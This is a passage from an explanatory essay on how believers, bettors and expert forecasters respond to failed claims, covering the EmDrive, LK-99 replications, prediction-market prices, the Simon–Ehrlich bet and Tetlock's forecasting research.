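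Several hopeful posters followed Barry-1, a satellite that carried thrusters based on a different theory, quantised inertia. One said beforehand that the orbit should stop shrinking if the drives worked. That is a signpost, an observable event that would change a forecast. A later post reported that the satellite's altitude was holding. But one poster found that the satellite's reported and calculated speeds differed by 1.6 kilometres a second, and suggested looking for better data. Someone else wondered whether the operators had switched the thrusters on yet.

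By 2024 outsiders were less patient. Hackaday's *The Myth of Propellantless Space Propulsion Refuses to Die* (2024) covered newer claims. Below the article, one commenter listed the EmDrive and several other failed drives and asked for visible thrust. Another replied that one of the newer inventors had data and would discuss it. The first commenter was using the record of earlier drives to set prior odds for the newer claims, which is reasonable when a new claim resembles a series of failed ones.

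### Shawyer's reply

On 3 April 2021, days after the Dresden result made headlines, Shawyer told an online conference that the test could never have worked. Tajmar's team had copied NASA's cavity, which has flat ends, and Shawyer said these prevent the travelling waves an EmDrive needs. He said he had explained this to Tajmar in October 2017, and added, "And bless him, he's spent four years proving that I was right", according to The Debrief's *EmDrive Propulsion Inventor Defiant in Face of Failed Tests*.

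He may well have raised the objection before the result. SPR Ltd posted a note on the principles of EmDrive design in September 2017, and anyone can check whether it rules out flat ends. If it does, the objection was not just an excuse made after the result.

Shawyer's treatment of earlier results is harder to defend. In 2012 his company promoted the Chinese result, noting that it came from a standard instrument for testing ion engines. In October 2014 he announced that eight sets of data from four organisations had verified his theory, and in July 2015 he added Dresden's latest data to a presentation. He could say that each test used a different cavity, but he seems to have examined the equipment much more closely when the result was bad for his theory.

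The objection passes the first part of Lakatos's test because it predicts that a cavity with the right shape will produce thrust. The Dresden team reported on a cavity with a different geometry later in 2021, and that December Shawyer posted a note arguing that this geometry was wrong too. He could settle the matter by giving an independent laboratory a cavity he approves of. At the April conference, he said the next steps were to fly EmDrive spacecraft and small drones, and that this would become known over the next few years. SPR Ltd has since closed and let its patents expire, which it said would allow anyone to make the thrusters. In December 2023, Shawyer published a book arguing for the thrusters. He had worked on the EmDrive since 2001, so his identity commitment was very strong.

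### LK-99 and the copper sulfide in it

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance and expels magnetic fields. Every superconductor confirmed by 2023 needed cooling or enormous pressure. That July, Sukbae Lee, Jihoon Kim and their colleagues claimed that LK-99, named for Lee's and Kim's initials and the year 1999, worked at ordinary pressure up to about 127 °C. Their evidence was a video of a flake partly floating above a magnet, a sharp drop in resistance near that temperature, sudden jumps in voltage as they raised the current, and a strong repulsion of magnetic fields.

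*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues, 2023) traced almost all of this to an impurity. The published recipe also makes copper sulfide (Cu₂S), which changes crystal structure, and with it resistance, at a little over 100 °C. The University of Houston group made two samples with copper sulfide and, by a different route, a third without it. They also tested pure copper sulfide. The two impure samples and the pure copper sulfide showed electrical and magnetic anomalies like those the Korean team reported. The third sample showed none and barely conducted electricity.

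The voltage jumps happened because the current heated the copper sulfide until its structure changed. The magnetic repulsion in the Korean data was stronger than a perfect superconductor's, which is impossible. In the video, the flake's heavy end never left the magnet, so it was not floating as a superconductor would.

Like the Dresden team, the Houston group could produce most of the effect and then remove it. Believers therefore can't use their usual excuse that the group got the recipe wrong, because its samples behaved like the originals.

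Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, reached the same verdict on LK-99 much earlier and more simply. Her student followed the recipe and got some transparent crystals, whereas the Korean photographs showed an opaque material. If pure LK-99 is transparent, something else was causing the interesting behaviour. In *A Conversation with Leslie Schoop* (Lemonick, 2024), she said she joined the public argument only after theorists posted calculations that seemed to explain the superconductivity but assumed a crystal structure nobody had yet confirmed. A call to discuss the theory drew 3,000 people. She still thought the debate had been mostly reasonable, and didn't think anyone had committed fraud.

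### The Korean videos, comments and news articles

Kim, Luo and Jho (2025), in *Perception and argumentation in the LK-99 superconductivity controversy*, studied the debate in South Korea. They collected 797 YouTube videos, 71,096 comments and 1,329 news articles, all in Korean, from 23 July 2023 to 23 August 2024. They trained a language model on 200,000 labelled film reviews and used it to label each item's tone as positive, neutral or negative. By their own check, it was right about 80% of the time. They then had GPT-4 sort the arguments into ten types, such as citing an expert or pointing to consequences.

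Interest collapsed quickly. August 2023 alone accounts for 66% of the articles, 56% of the videos and 77% of the comments. Volume fell until October. It recovered slightly in December, when a committee of the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics reported finding no evidence for the claim, and again in March 2024, when the LK-99 team presented PCPOSOS, a version with added sulfur that they said was a room-temperature superconductor.

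| Period | Event | News articles | Videos | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | First papers | Most positive | Many negative | Mostly negative |
| August 2023 | Replications fail | Negative | Many negative | Mostly negative |
| September–November 2023 | Interest fades | Stable | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
| December 2023 | Committee rejects the claim | Negative | Sharp rise in negative | Mostly negative |
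| Early 2024 | Team promotes PCPOSOS | Positive | Mostly positive | Briefly more positive in February |
| April 2024 | Scientists voice doubts again | Less positive | Slightly less positive | Mostly negative |

The tone of the articles and videos followed the news, while the comments under the videos stayed negative almost throughout. Kim and colleagues, who did not measure scientific literacy, suggest that commenters were judging the claim critically, and perhaps that scientific literacy had improved. Elsewhere they suggest that limited scientific literacy may explain why so few comments contained a recognisable argument.

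The gap has simpler explanations. People who make videos want viewers, and a possible Korean breakthrough attracts more of them than a story about an impurity. Commenters may be negative about most things, and the study didn't compare these comments with those on other science videos. A model trained on film reviews may also make different mistakes on sarcastic comments than on newspaper articles. If it is right 80% of the time on every kind of text, a set of comments that is 70% negative and 30% positive will look only 62% negative. Such uniform errors make real differences look smaller, but errors that vary between sources could create differences that aren't there.

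The bigger problem is that a comment's tone doesn't reliably show what its writer believes. Someone who writes "these jealous professors are ruining it for Korea" sounds negative but believes in LK-99, while someone who writes "what a fun few weeks, thank you all" sounds positive but may have stopped believing. The February 2024 rise is also hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues attribute it to the announcement of PCPOSOS but date the team's presentation to 4 March. Word may have got out early, or something else may have improved the mood.

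Four-fifths of comments contained no recognisable argument, compared with about 15% of articles and videos. Kim and colleagues rightly warn that a short comment without an argument isn't necessarily irrational. One argument they cite is the classic argument from ignorance that LK-99 must be real because nobody has decisively disproved it. The 20 most popular channels made about 13% of the videos and got 76% of the views, and only three of them specialised in science. Most viewers therefore heard about LK-99 from entertainers, and counting every video equally doesn't reflect what people watched.

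Lee and Zhai (2025), in *Reconceptualizing epistemic dependence for future scientific literacy*, cover the first months, from July to December 2023, with a wider mix of sources, including search traffic, scientists' discussions, news and social media. They describe three phases, in which the claim spread, scientists disagreed while the public grew confused and share prices swung, and scientists refuted the claim. They use the Hype Cycle, a consulting firm's model of how excitement about a technology rises and falls, and a study that starts from that model will tend to find a rise and a fall. Their study also ends before PCPOSOS.

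The most useful observation is that the LK-99 team helped refute its own claim by presenting itself as a group of scientists and publishing a recipe and data, which others could test within days. Theranos presented itself as a company with trade secrets, and its claims lasted much longer.

### PCPOSOS and the search at lower temperatures

The committee's December rejection of LK-99 didn't strictly apply to its successor, PCPOSOS, which nobody had tested yet. But the team behind PCPOSOS had already misread the same kinds of signal in LK-99, a closely related compound, so a sensible observer would have started with lower odds on PCPOSOS than on LK-99. Adding sulfur was also an awkward choice, because a sulfur compound had caused the original confusion.

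In *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials*, Teknowijoyo, Napoletani and colleagues (2026) agree that copper sulfide explains the 2023 data. They set aside the room-temperature claim, though they mention "very intriguing behavior" above room temperature in some of their samples. Instead, they ask whether related materials might superconduct at lower temperatures.

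At first their samples looked promising. On cooling, the samples' magnetism changed in a way that resembles a superconductor expelling a magnetic field, and one measure of the change fell in the range researchers often associate with superconductors. Stronger magnetic fields should suppress superconductivity and push the change to lower temperatures, but when they applied stronger fields, the change moved to higher temperatures. They concluded that tiny magnetic clusters were freezing in place. A pellet of ordinary covellite, another copper sulfide (CuS), behaved similarly.

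This is a good example of enthusiasts testing their own hopes, since they looked for a result that would rule out superconductivity and reported it when they found it. However, "LK-99 family" has come to mean materials that people make by related recipes. By the enthusiasts' own analysis, the four samples were 65% to 81% covellite by weight, and three contained no detectable lead phosphate, the compound that LK-99 is supposed to be. They propose looking for superconductors among copper sulfides with unusual proportions, perhaps with added molybdenum. That may be a reasonable research project, but even if it succeeded, it would not support the 2023 claim.

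### Who and what the archives leave out

Dated posts are good evidence about excuses but much worse evidence about how many people changed their minds. They can show whether Shawyer objected to the cavity before or after the test, that March's readers had no data in 2015, or that someone identified the right thing to watch on Barry-1.

Moderators remove some of the evidence. Physics Forums' ban left little record of what its members thought between the 2016 paper and the 2021 refutation. On a forum for players of the spaceflight game *Kerbal Space Program*, moderators had already locked an older thread when rfmwguy offered, in *EmDrive Builder will Answer Questions*, to discuss two cavities he had built. Archives can also lose earlier versions. One long argument on the Sufficient Velocity forum is titled *EM Drive System No Longer Further Confirmed*, which looks like an edited version of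 a more hopeful title that readers can no longer see.

Some people hold back their opinions. Schoop told Lemonick that she would not have told a journalist that LK-99 had no chance, although she privately thought so. Some scientists she respected were less certain, and she wondered whether she was being too harsh. Anyone counting sceptics by their public statements in the first days would have missed one of the best informed. Believers may hold back too, especially on a forum whose welcome text calls their interest pseudoscience.

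The largest gap in these archives is the later views of people who stopped posting, which can cause survivorship bias. Comments on LK-99 fell sharply after August 2023, and the totals don't show how many people changed their minds and how many lost interest. The bias can also make a community look more willing to change its mind than it was, when an influx of sceptics to a subreddit is mistaken for believers converting.

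Kim and colleagues collected the commenters' user IDs but report monthly totals. With the IDs, they could have followed everyone who expressed a view before the first replications failed, and messaged some of those who stopped commenting. Even that would produce statements in words, whereas people betting on LK-99 had to give probabilities.

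## What betting prices recorded about cold fusion and LK-99

Betting prices are the closest thing to a measurement of how belief in cold fusion and LK-99 changed over time. A bettor who loses faith in a technology can sell, and the sale leaves a dated price. The cold fusion prices come from a tiny office market in 1990, and the LK-99 prices come from several large online markets in 2023.

### From a price to a probability

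In the simplest prediction market, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects to collect 40 cents on average, so she expects to profit by buying at 30 cents or selling at 50. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody with money left to bet thinks the price is wrong by enough to trade on. Observers then read a price of 32 cents as a 32% probability. If buyers are offering 31 cents and sellers want 33, analysts usually take the midpoint.

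A betting price is only as informative as its contract, because traders are pricing the chance that the contract's resolution criteria will be met. These criteria are the written rules, fixed in advance, that decide how a question is settled.

### Two markets on an office wall

In 1990 Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, was a consultant to Xanadu, a software company developing a system of linked documents, and set up a market on cold fusion for its staff. According to *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the market was on whether, by 1 January 1991, a device smaller than a litre would generate over one watt more than it consumed, from fusion at room temperature. The power consumed had to include a share of the energy used to make the components.

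With only eighteen traders, a seller might wait days for a buyer, so Hanson put a paper "market-maker" on the common room wall that always quoted a price at which anyone could trade. This kind of market-maker loses money on average, which is what the organiser pays for the information. Everyone's current stakes were also on display.

The price slowly fell, reaching 7% in May 1990. Hanson gave no opening price, so the size of the fall is unknown. The 7% understates how likely traders thought it was that cold fusion was real, because the contract had less than eight months left. For example, a trader who gave the effect a 20% chance of being real and, if it was real, a 35% chance of powering such a device in time would have arrived at 7%.

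That May, a new market replaced the cold fusion one, on whether Xanadu would deliver its own product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping, then 85, died. The price started at around 70%. Autodesk, Xanadu's owner, withdrew its support in 1992, and the product still hadn't shipped when Deng died in 1997, almost seven years after the market opened. So people who had lost confidence in cold fusion were wrongly confident about their own product.

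Traders may have exaggerated some of that confidence, because the bets weren't anonymous and colleagues could see when a programmer bet against the product. Marc Stiegler, the manager, had backed the market to get staff thinking about the risk of late delivery. A former employee who commented on the post instead blamed the traders' limited knowledge. They were all software developers who followed the code and the test customers closely, but none of them knew much about events at the parent company. In the same post, Hanson called market prices "remarkably robust against biases", which is hard to reconcile with this market.

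Physicists made a similar mistake about dates. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* quotes a newspaper story about the bookmaker Ladbrokes, which offered odds of 500 to 1 against anyone detecting gravitational waves by 2010. Researchers working on the search rushed to bet that they would succeed, and by the time Ladbrokes stopped taking bets the odds were 2 to 1, an implied chance of 33%. The first detection came in 2015. The early bettors only needed to believe that the chance was above 0.2%, so their bets were sensible. Those who bet at 2 to 1 were right that the waves could be detected but too optimistic about how soon.

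### LK-99 in July and August 2023

Four sites took forecasts on LK-99. Manifold uses play money called mana, Polymarket takes cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, takes dollars. On Metaculus, people forecast for points without trading.

The Korean papers appeared on 22 July. Three days later a post by Alex Kaplan, who ran a frozen-coffee company and had a physics degree, made them famous. A Manifold market opened the same day and briefly reached almost 90%, according to Erik Hoel's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets* in The Intrinsic Perspective. At 10:52 p.m. on 31 July Kaplan shared a paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory whose simulations seemed to support the claim. By 11 p.m. the Manifold price was 66%. A chart published with investingLive's *Superconductor optimism grows as scientists find more signs that it's real* (2023) showed Polymarket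 above 50% on 1 August.

The fall was almost as quick. Manifold was back to about one in three by 2 August, according to Roots of Progress (2023). Forum members quoted the Polymarket price as news came in, in Scanalyst's *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (2023). They gave it as 32 cents, then 14 cents alongside a report that the material was novel but not a superconductor, and 8 cents after a Beijing group traced the drop in resistance to copper sulfide. Converted to odds, the step from 32 to 14 cents is a likelihood ratio of 0.35, close to the 0.32 for a failed replication in the worked example of a device with a plain recipe. The step from 14 to 8 cents is a ratio of 0.53. Traders seem to have treated the news as ordinary bad news and discounted it little, though other reports from the same days may also have moved the price.

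Accounts of the peak price disagree. Hoel puts it at 60–70% on most of the big markets. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), says Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s to 50s, and a Manifold employee recalled that the site's main market stayed well below 40%. The accounts may differ because there were several markets and because an hour-long spike doesn't show on a daily chart. Alexander's range is the best single summary. He put prices at 5–10% by late August.

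| Site | What "Yes" required | Deadline | High | Late August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold | A convincing independent demonstration that LK-99 superconducts, preprints allowed | End of 2024 | 40s, with a spike to 66% | 5% |
| Polymarket | At least two independent replications | End of 2023 | 40s to 50s | 5–10% |
| Kalshi | A journal paper from other institutions reporting any room-temperature superconductor | End of 2024 | 40s to 50s | 5–10% |
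| Metaculus | Success in the first independent replication attempt | 1 July 2024 | 10% | Settled as No |

### Why Metaculus gave 10%

On 31 July, Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two large markets agreed to within 1%, while Metaculus was far lower. He suspected that the difference came from the wording. The two markets were on whether any replication would succeed, while Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) was only about the first.

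The wording alone could account for the whole gap. A forecaster might give LK-99 a 35% chance of being real. She might also expect 80% of attempts to fail even if it is real, because the recipe is finicky, and 5% of laboratories to report a success by mistake if it isn't. Her probability that the first attempt is reported as a success would then be 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.05, or about 10%. If she expected only 30% of attempts to fail, it would be 28%, though her opinion of LK-99 would be the same. The 417 people who answered on Metaculus may also have been more sceptical than the bettors, but we can't tell that from the 10%.

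Metaculus settled that question as No on 1 August, when Polymarket's price was above 50%. The first experimental check had failed, but traders were paying more attention to a computer simulation.

Other rules were looser. Kalshi's *Room-temp superconductor validated in 2024?* depended on a journal paper reporting such a material, so a flawed paper could have triggered a payout. *Nature* had already published a room-temperature claim in March 2023 that turned out to have serious problems. Kalshi's contract terms also didn't require the material to be LK-99. QuantumObserver, who ran the main Manifold market, rewrote its rules on 27 July and again on 5 August, as Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) records. The second version allowed laboratories to remove impurities but not to add new materials, and it reserved the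 right to settle at a probability if experts were split. QuantumObserver was trying to be fair to the original question, but anyone who had bought on 26 July ended up holding a bet on rules written after they bought.

### Were the traders foolish?

On 31 July Alexander thought the agreement between markets suggested they were "doing their job". Four weeks later he wrote, "I claim they were dumb." The agreement was weak evidence because traders could see one another's prices and were reading the same posts, so two markets within 1% of each other were not independent.

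Alexander argues that the markets followed media excitement while the best physicists he knew were very sceptical. He had bet on No himself, and made $30 on Kalshi. At Manifold, the largest bets on No came from people with established records, including superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests) and others at the top of the site's rankings. The largest bets on Yes came from people nobody had heard of. This split is better evidence against the markets than the outcome, because a 40% forecast isn't refuted when the event fails to happen. A consistent split between experienced and inexperienced bettors suggests that the information to do better was already available.

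Expert opinion was less uniform than Alexander implies. The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes a widely read blog on drug research, was "guardedly optimistic" on 1 August. The day before, The NESS (2023), a sceptic's blog, had concluded "probably not, but it's not impossible". Neither view supports a probability of 50%, but 15% would have been compatible with both.

Hoel matched the price to Google searches by the day and to Kaplan's posts by the hour, and concluded that the markets had worked as an "excitement barometer". He thinks this problem is built into such markets, because traders can profit by guessing what others will do next and selling to them before the truth comes out. For example, Polymarket (2023) opened a second market on whether the first market's average LK-99 price on 6 August would fall between 15 and 65 cents. Traders could bet on that without an opinion about superconductors,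 and 77 of them put $201,000 through it.

In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, one reader argued that markets can't be expected to ignore a viral story and should be judged by how fast they recover. By that standard the LK-99 market did well. Polymarket's price fell from above 50% on 1 August to about 10% by the time Alexander posted Astral Codex Ten's *Links For August 2023* (2023), roughly a week later. On 23 August the University of Illinois (2023) quoted a *Nature* report that many specialists were now confident that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor. Another reader pointed out that people who believed the hype and held on to Yes lost their stakes. Unlike a share in a fashionable company, the contract had a settlement date, so a sceptic could bet on No and wait.

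A third reply was that these markets were too small and new, and that more money would fix them. Hoel answered that the busiest markets had been the worst. Later data partly support him. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by the head of a company that sells AI forecasts, covered thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on useful subjects. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only among contracts that lasted 90 days or more. One explanation it gives is that entertaining topics attract less informed traders, and experts take time to join.

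Betting real money on LK-99 took time. Polymarket required cryptocurrency, and Kalshi's market wasn't open yet on 2 August. Once it opened, Alexander couldn't move his money there quickly enough to bet as much as he wanted. Manifold let newcomers trade at once, and Manifold (2023) told its investors that LK-99 had brought in 277,000 visitors in 30 days, with changes in the price becoming news and "driving further virality". In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) had hoped for the opposite, expecting published odds to weaken staged media events because an announcement that didn't move the price would hardly be news. The LK-99 announcements did move the price, and the price changes drew more attention to the announcements.

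The speed of the recovery is a fair defence of the traders, but it didn't help anyone who consulted the price on 1 August. For studying enthusiasts, though, Hoel's complaint is almost a point in the price's favour, because a price that follows excitement is a good record of how excited people were, even though it is a poor forecast.

### A bet lost without a change of view

Bets between named people show how the loser reacted, which a price can't. The best-known one began in 1980, when the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's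 side would pay it if they cost less. All five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off a skyscraper and says on the way down that everything is fine so far, and he did not change his views.

Ehrlich had some excuse, because metal prices were high in 1980, and economists who later reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 found that his side would have won more often than not. A test that depends so heavily on the starting year is weak evidence about scarcity in either direction. But Ehrlich had picked the metals, and he should have raised any doubts about them before the bet. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 other measures, including global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted measures of human welfare.

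People can pay a lost bet without changing their minds. Ehrlich also had a decade between making the bet and paying it, which gave him plenty of time to find reasons why the result didn't matter.

### What a price leaves out

Prices are more precise than forum posts, in which "cautiously excited" could mean 10% or 60%, and nobody can quietly revise a price after the result. But a low price on a distant event is hard to interpret. At the end of August 2023, a bet against LK-99 on Manifold cost 95 and would pay 100 in 16 months, a return of about 4% a year. A trader with real money could have earned more from US Treasury bills, and Manifold's play money also has other uses on the site, so even someone certain that LK-99 had failed had little reason to push the Yes price below 5%. The price was still 4% two-thirds of the way through 2024, and traders disagreed about whether the cause was tied-up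 money or the number of Yes shares. On Metaculus, where forecasting ties up no money, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023) finished at 0.1%. So the last few per cent on Manifold mostly didn't reflect remaining belief in LK-99.

At least one believer, a user called MoritzAngermann, was still buying Yes near the end, though. Asked why, he said he was "trying to will this into reality". When the stakes are small, a bettor who enjoys backing a cause may be happy to lose. Feeling can also influence markets with much more money at stake. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a declared pandemic that year at 19%, and it later fell to 5% with about $14 million traded. An infectious-disease researcher called the true chance "very, very low" in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could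 forecast the future of science*. In the same article, the finance researcher Richard Borghesi warns that a price may reflect only "short-term sentiment or the way a contract happens to be written".

A betting price also gives more weight to people who bet more, so it can differ from the average opinion. The Manifold employee who replied to Hoel reported that twice as many traders bet Yes as No, but that the No traders each staked about three times as much. A headcount would therefore have made the crowd look more hopeful than the price did. Both measures leave out people who never bet, including many physicists who thought the claim was nonsense.

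A price can fall without anyone changing their mind. If ten enthusiasts hold Yes shares and a wealthy sceptic bets No, the price can drop from 40% to 10% while all ten believe what they did before. Manifold's trades are public and carry usernames, so someone could check which early Yes buyers sold as the replications failed.

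## How forecasters respond to being wrong: tournaments and experiments

Trading records can show who sold LK-99 shares after the replications failed, but not why others kept theirs. Roger Shawyer may have stuck with the EmDrive because he had worked on it for twenty years, or because he honestly thought the Dresden team had built the wrong cavity. Either explanation fits what he said. Psychologists can learn a bit more about such reasons by recording what people think a result would mean before it arrives, or by giving some people, chosen at random, a small stake in a belief.

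### Experts held to their own odds

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to predict events. After almost 20 years he had more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts, and he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, and they barely beat a rule of giving every outcome one chance in three. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

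On some questions, Tetlock also asked the experts how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule needs only these three answers, so they determined in advance how much each result should change the experts' confidence. After the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were.

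How much the experts changed their minds depended on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" piece together many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of the amount their own estimates required and foxes by 59%, according to LeCompte's review *Expert Political Judgment*. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. Some hedgehogs grew more confident after being wrong.

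Suppose a hedgehog and a fox are each 75% sure of their view. Then an event occurs that both had given a 20% chance if they were right and a 60% chance if they were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Later, another event occurs that both had given an 80% chance if they were right and a 40% chance if they were wrong, a ratio of 2.

| | At the start | After the failure | After the success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
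| Bayes' rule | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Fox | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| Hedgehog | 75% | 70% | 80% |

Taken together, the two results should leave both experts less confident than they began. The hedgehog ends up more confident.

Collins partly defends the experts because they were filling in a survey with little at stake and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. An expert who later realises he overstated how much an outcome would matter as evidence is right to move less than his original numbers imply. But that correction should apply to good news as well as bad. The foxes fit this defence well, moving about 60% as far as their numbers implied after both good and bad news. The hedgehogs updated almost fully on good news and discounted only the bad.

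### Seven excuses

LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used when they had been wrong, and technology enthusiasts have used something close to each. The match is loosest for "it almost happened", because a material can't nearly be a superconductor in the way that a coup can nearly succeed, so a believer has to point to something else that almost happened. The remark about timing comes from the futurist Anders Sandberg, who was discussing overdue forecasts about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells.

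| Excuse | An enthusiast's version |
| --- | --- |
| The test was flawed | Shawyer said the Dresden team had tested a cavity with the wrong ends |
| An outside shock intervened | Tim Draper blamed the journalist who investigated Theranos |
| It almost happened | Teknowijoyo and colleagues set aside the room-temperature claim for LK-99 but mentioned "very intriguing behavior" above room temperature |
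| Only the timing was off | Sandberg said the forecasts had the speed wrong but perhaps not the outcome |
| Nobody can predict such things | Charles Beaudette said cold fusion cells that gave no heat lacked some unknown factor |
| It was the right mistake to make | Messinger and colleagues said a possible source of cheap clean energy deserves attention on weaker evidence |
| It was bad luck | Cold fusion supporters said a laboratory that tested only one electrode had probably just missed the heat |

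Some of the experts' excuses are decent arguments, especially the one about electrodes. Tetlock took them seriously enough to rescore the forecasts with partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous.

A better sign of bad faith is excusing your own errors but not a rival's. Collins reports that experts commonly said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none said the same of a rival's. Anyone who honestly thinks a near miss is weak evidence should think so about everybody's near misses. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had, and people who don't remember being wrong won't see a reason to change their minds.

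Vague language makes all this easier. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster whose prediction failed can always say that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. Stating a probability and a deadline rules out most of these excuses. If the deadline is 1 July, a success in August doesn't count.

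### Futurists and cultured meat

Public predictions about technology usually have no number or deadline. The programmer Dan Luu ran into this when trying to grade eight famous futurists, whom Luu took from Wikipedia's list to avoid hand-picking them. Five of the eight, including Buckminster Fuller and Alvin Toffler, had made predictions too vague, too few or too distant to score. Among the other three, Patrick Dixon got 10% of the gradable predictions right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

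For contrast, Luu also scored a few people remembered for good predictions. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Caplan's result shows the limit of a simple hit rate, since anyone can get a high one by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. A futurist with a 7% hit rate would also be well calibrated if he had called his predictions 7% likely.

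Luu also noticed that the poor predictors rarely reviewed their errors seriously. They promoted their next predictions by citing a few earlier ones that had come true, or nearly. The better predictors knew their subject in depth and tended to learn from past mistakes. This agrees with what Tetlock found, even though Luu had avoided reading other evaluations until the post was almost finished. But Luu chose the good predictors because they had been right, so any habit they share could be partly a result of how they were selected.

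In 2021, Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities collected 273 public predictions about cultured meat. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, 75 (89%) were wrong. Another 40 were due by the end of that year and looked likely to fail, which would bring the failure rate to 93%.

Sandberg suggested one reason for the lopsided result. People who think a technology is impossible, or who have no idea when it will arrive, seldom publish a date, so an audit of published dates mostly covers optimists. Companies also name early dates to attract money, and magazines repeat them, so 75 failures represent far fewer than 75 independent mistakes. The next company's date deserves very little weight. Finding out whether the people behind the old dates ever believed them, and what they concluded when the dates passed, would take a second study that followed them individually.

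### Frequent, small revisions

The best evidence on people who revise their forecasts well comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 of the project's forecasters, who worked alone on 481 questions about world affairs. The typical question stayed open for about three months. The average forecaster made two forecasts on each question and, when revising one, changed it by 20 percentage points.

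Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so a lucky run on one half couldn't produce the pattern. They report Brier scores on the original scale, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecasters' revisions | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
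| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

Forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than the rest. The most accurate 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, made about five forecasts per question once they worked in teams, and changed their forecasts by 11 points at a time.

The size and frequency of revisions seem to reflect different strengths. Forecasters who made small revisions did better on reasoning tests and were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved as a question went on. They also logged in more often and opened more news links.

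Telling people to make smaller updates would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if they had moved up to 30% less each time, and scores got worse by up to 4%. Moving 20% to 30% further would have improved scores, but only by 0.3%. About two-thirds of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions. By another measure, which compares how much a forecast moves with how uncertain it was at the start, the average forecaster moved too much. Errors in update size were small enough that the two methods gave opposite results on whether forecasters moved too much or too little.

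In one part of the study, about half the forecasters, chosen at random, took an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. They were 8% to 10% more accurate than the rest and made 12% smaller revisions, though the training never recommended small revisions. Because the training was assigned at random, it very probably caused the improvement. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that 29% of the gain came through smaller revisions, with a range of 9% to 55%. This estimate is less certain, because they didn't assign the size of revisions at random. The training may have improved people's first forecasts, which would lead to both smaller revisions and greater accuracy.

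Political news mostly comes in small pieces, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where news comes in rare, large jumps, as with drug trials. News about LK-99 was closer to the drug trial pattern. After the Houston group's copper sulfide tests, a believer should have lowered their probability that it was a superconductor most of the way to zero in one step. The tournament's questions were also ones that few American volunteers care deeply about, such as who would succeed the president of Zimbabwe.

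### Thirty-nine laboratories test dissonance

If having a stake in a belief distorts people's judgement, researchers should be able to change a belief by creating a small stake in it. Psychologists who followed Festinger tried to do this by having people write an essay for a position they opposed. People who felt free to refuse couldn't blame the experimenter for what they had written, so in theory they would ease their discomfort by moving towards the essay's position. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper tested this with 30 students and a proposed campus alcohol ban. They reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, when 0.3 to 0.4 is typical in social psychology.

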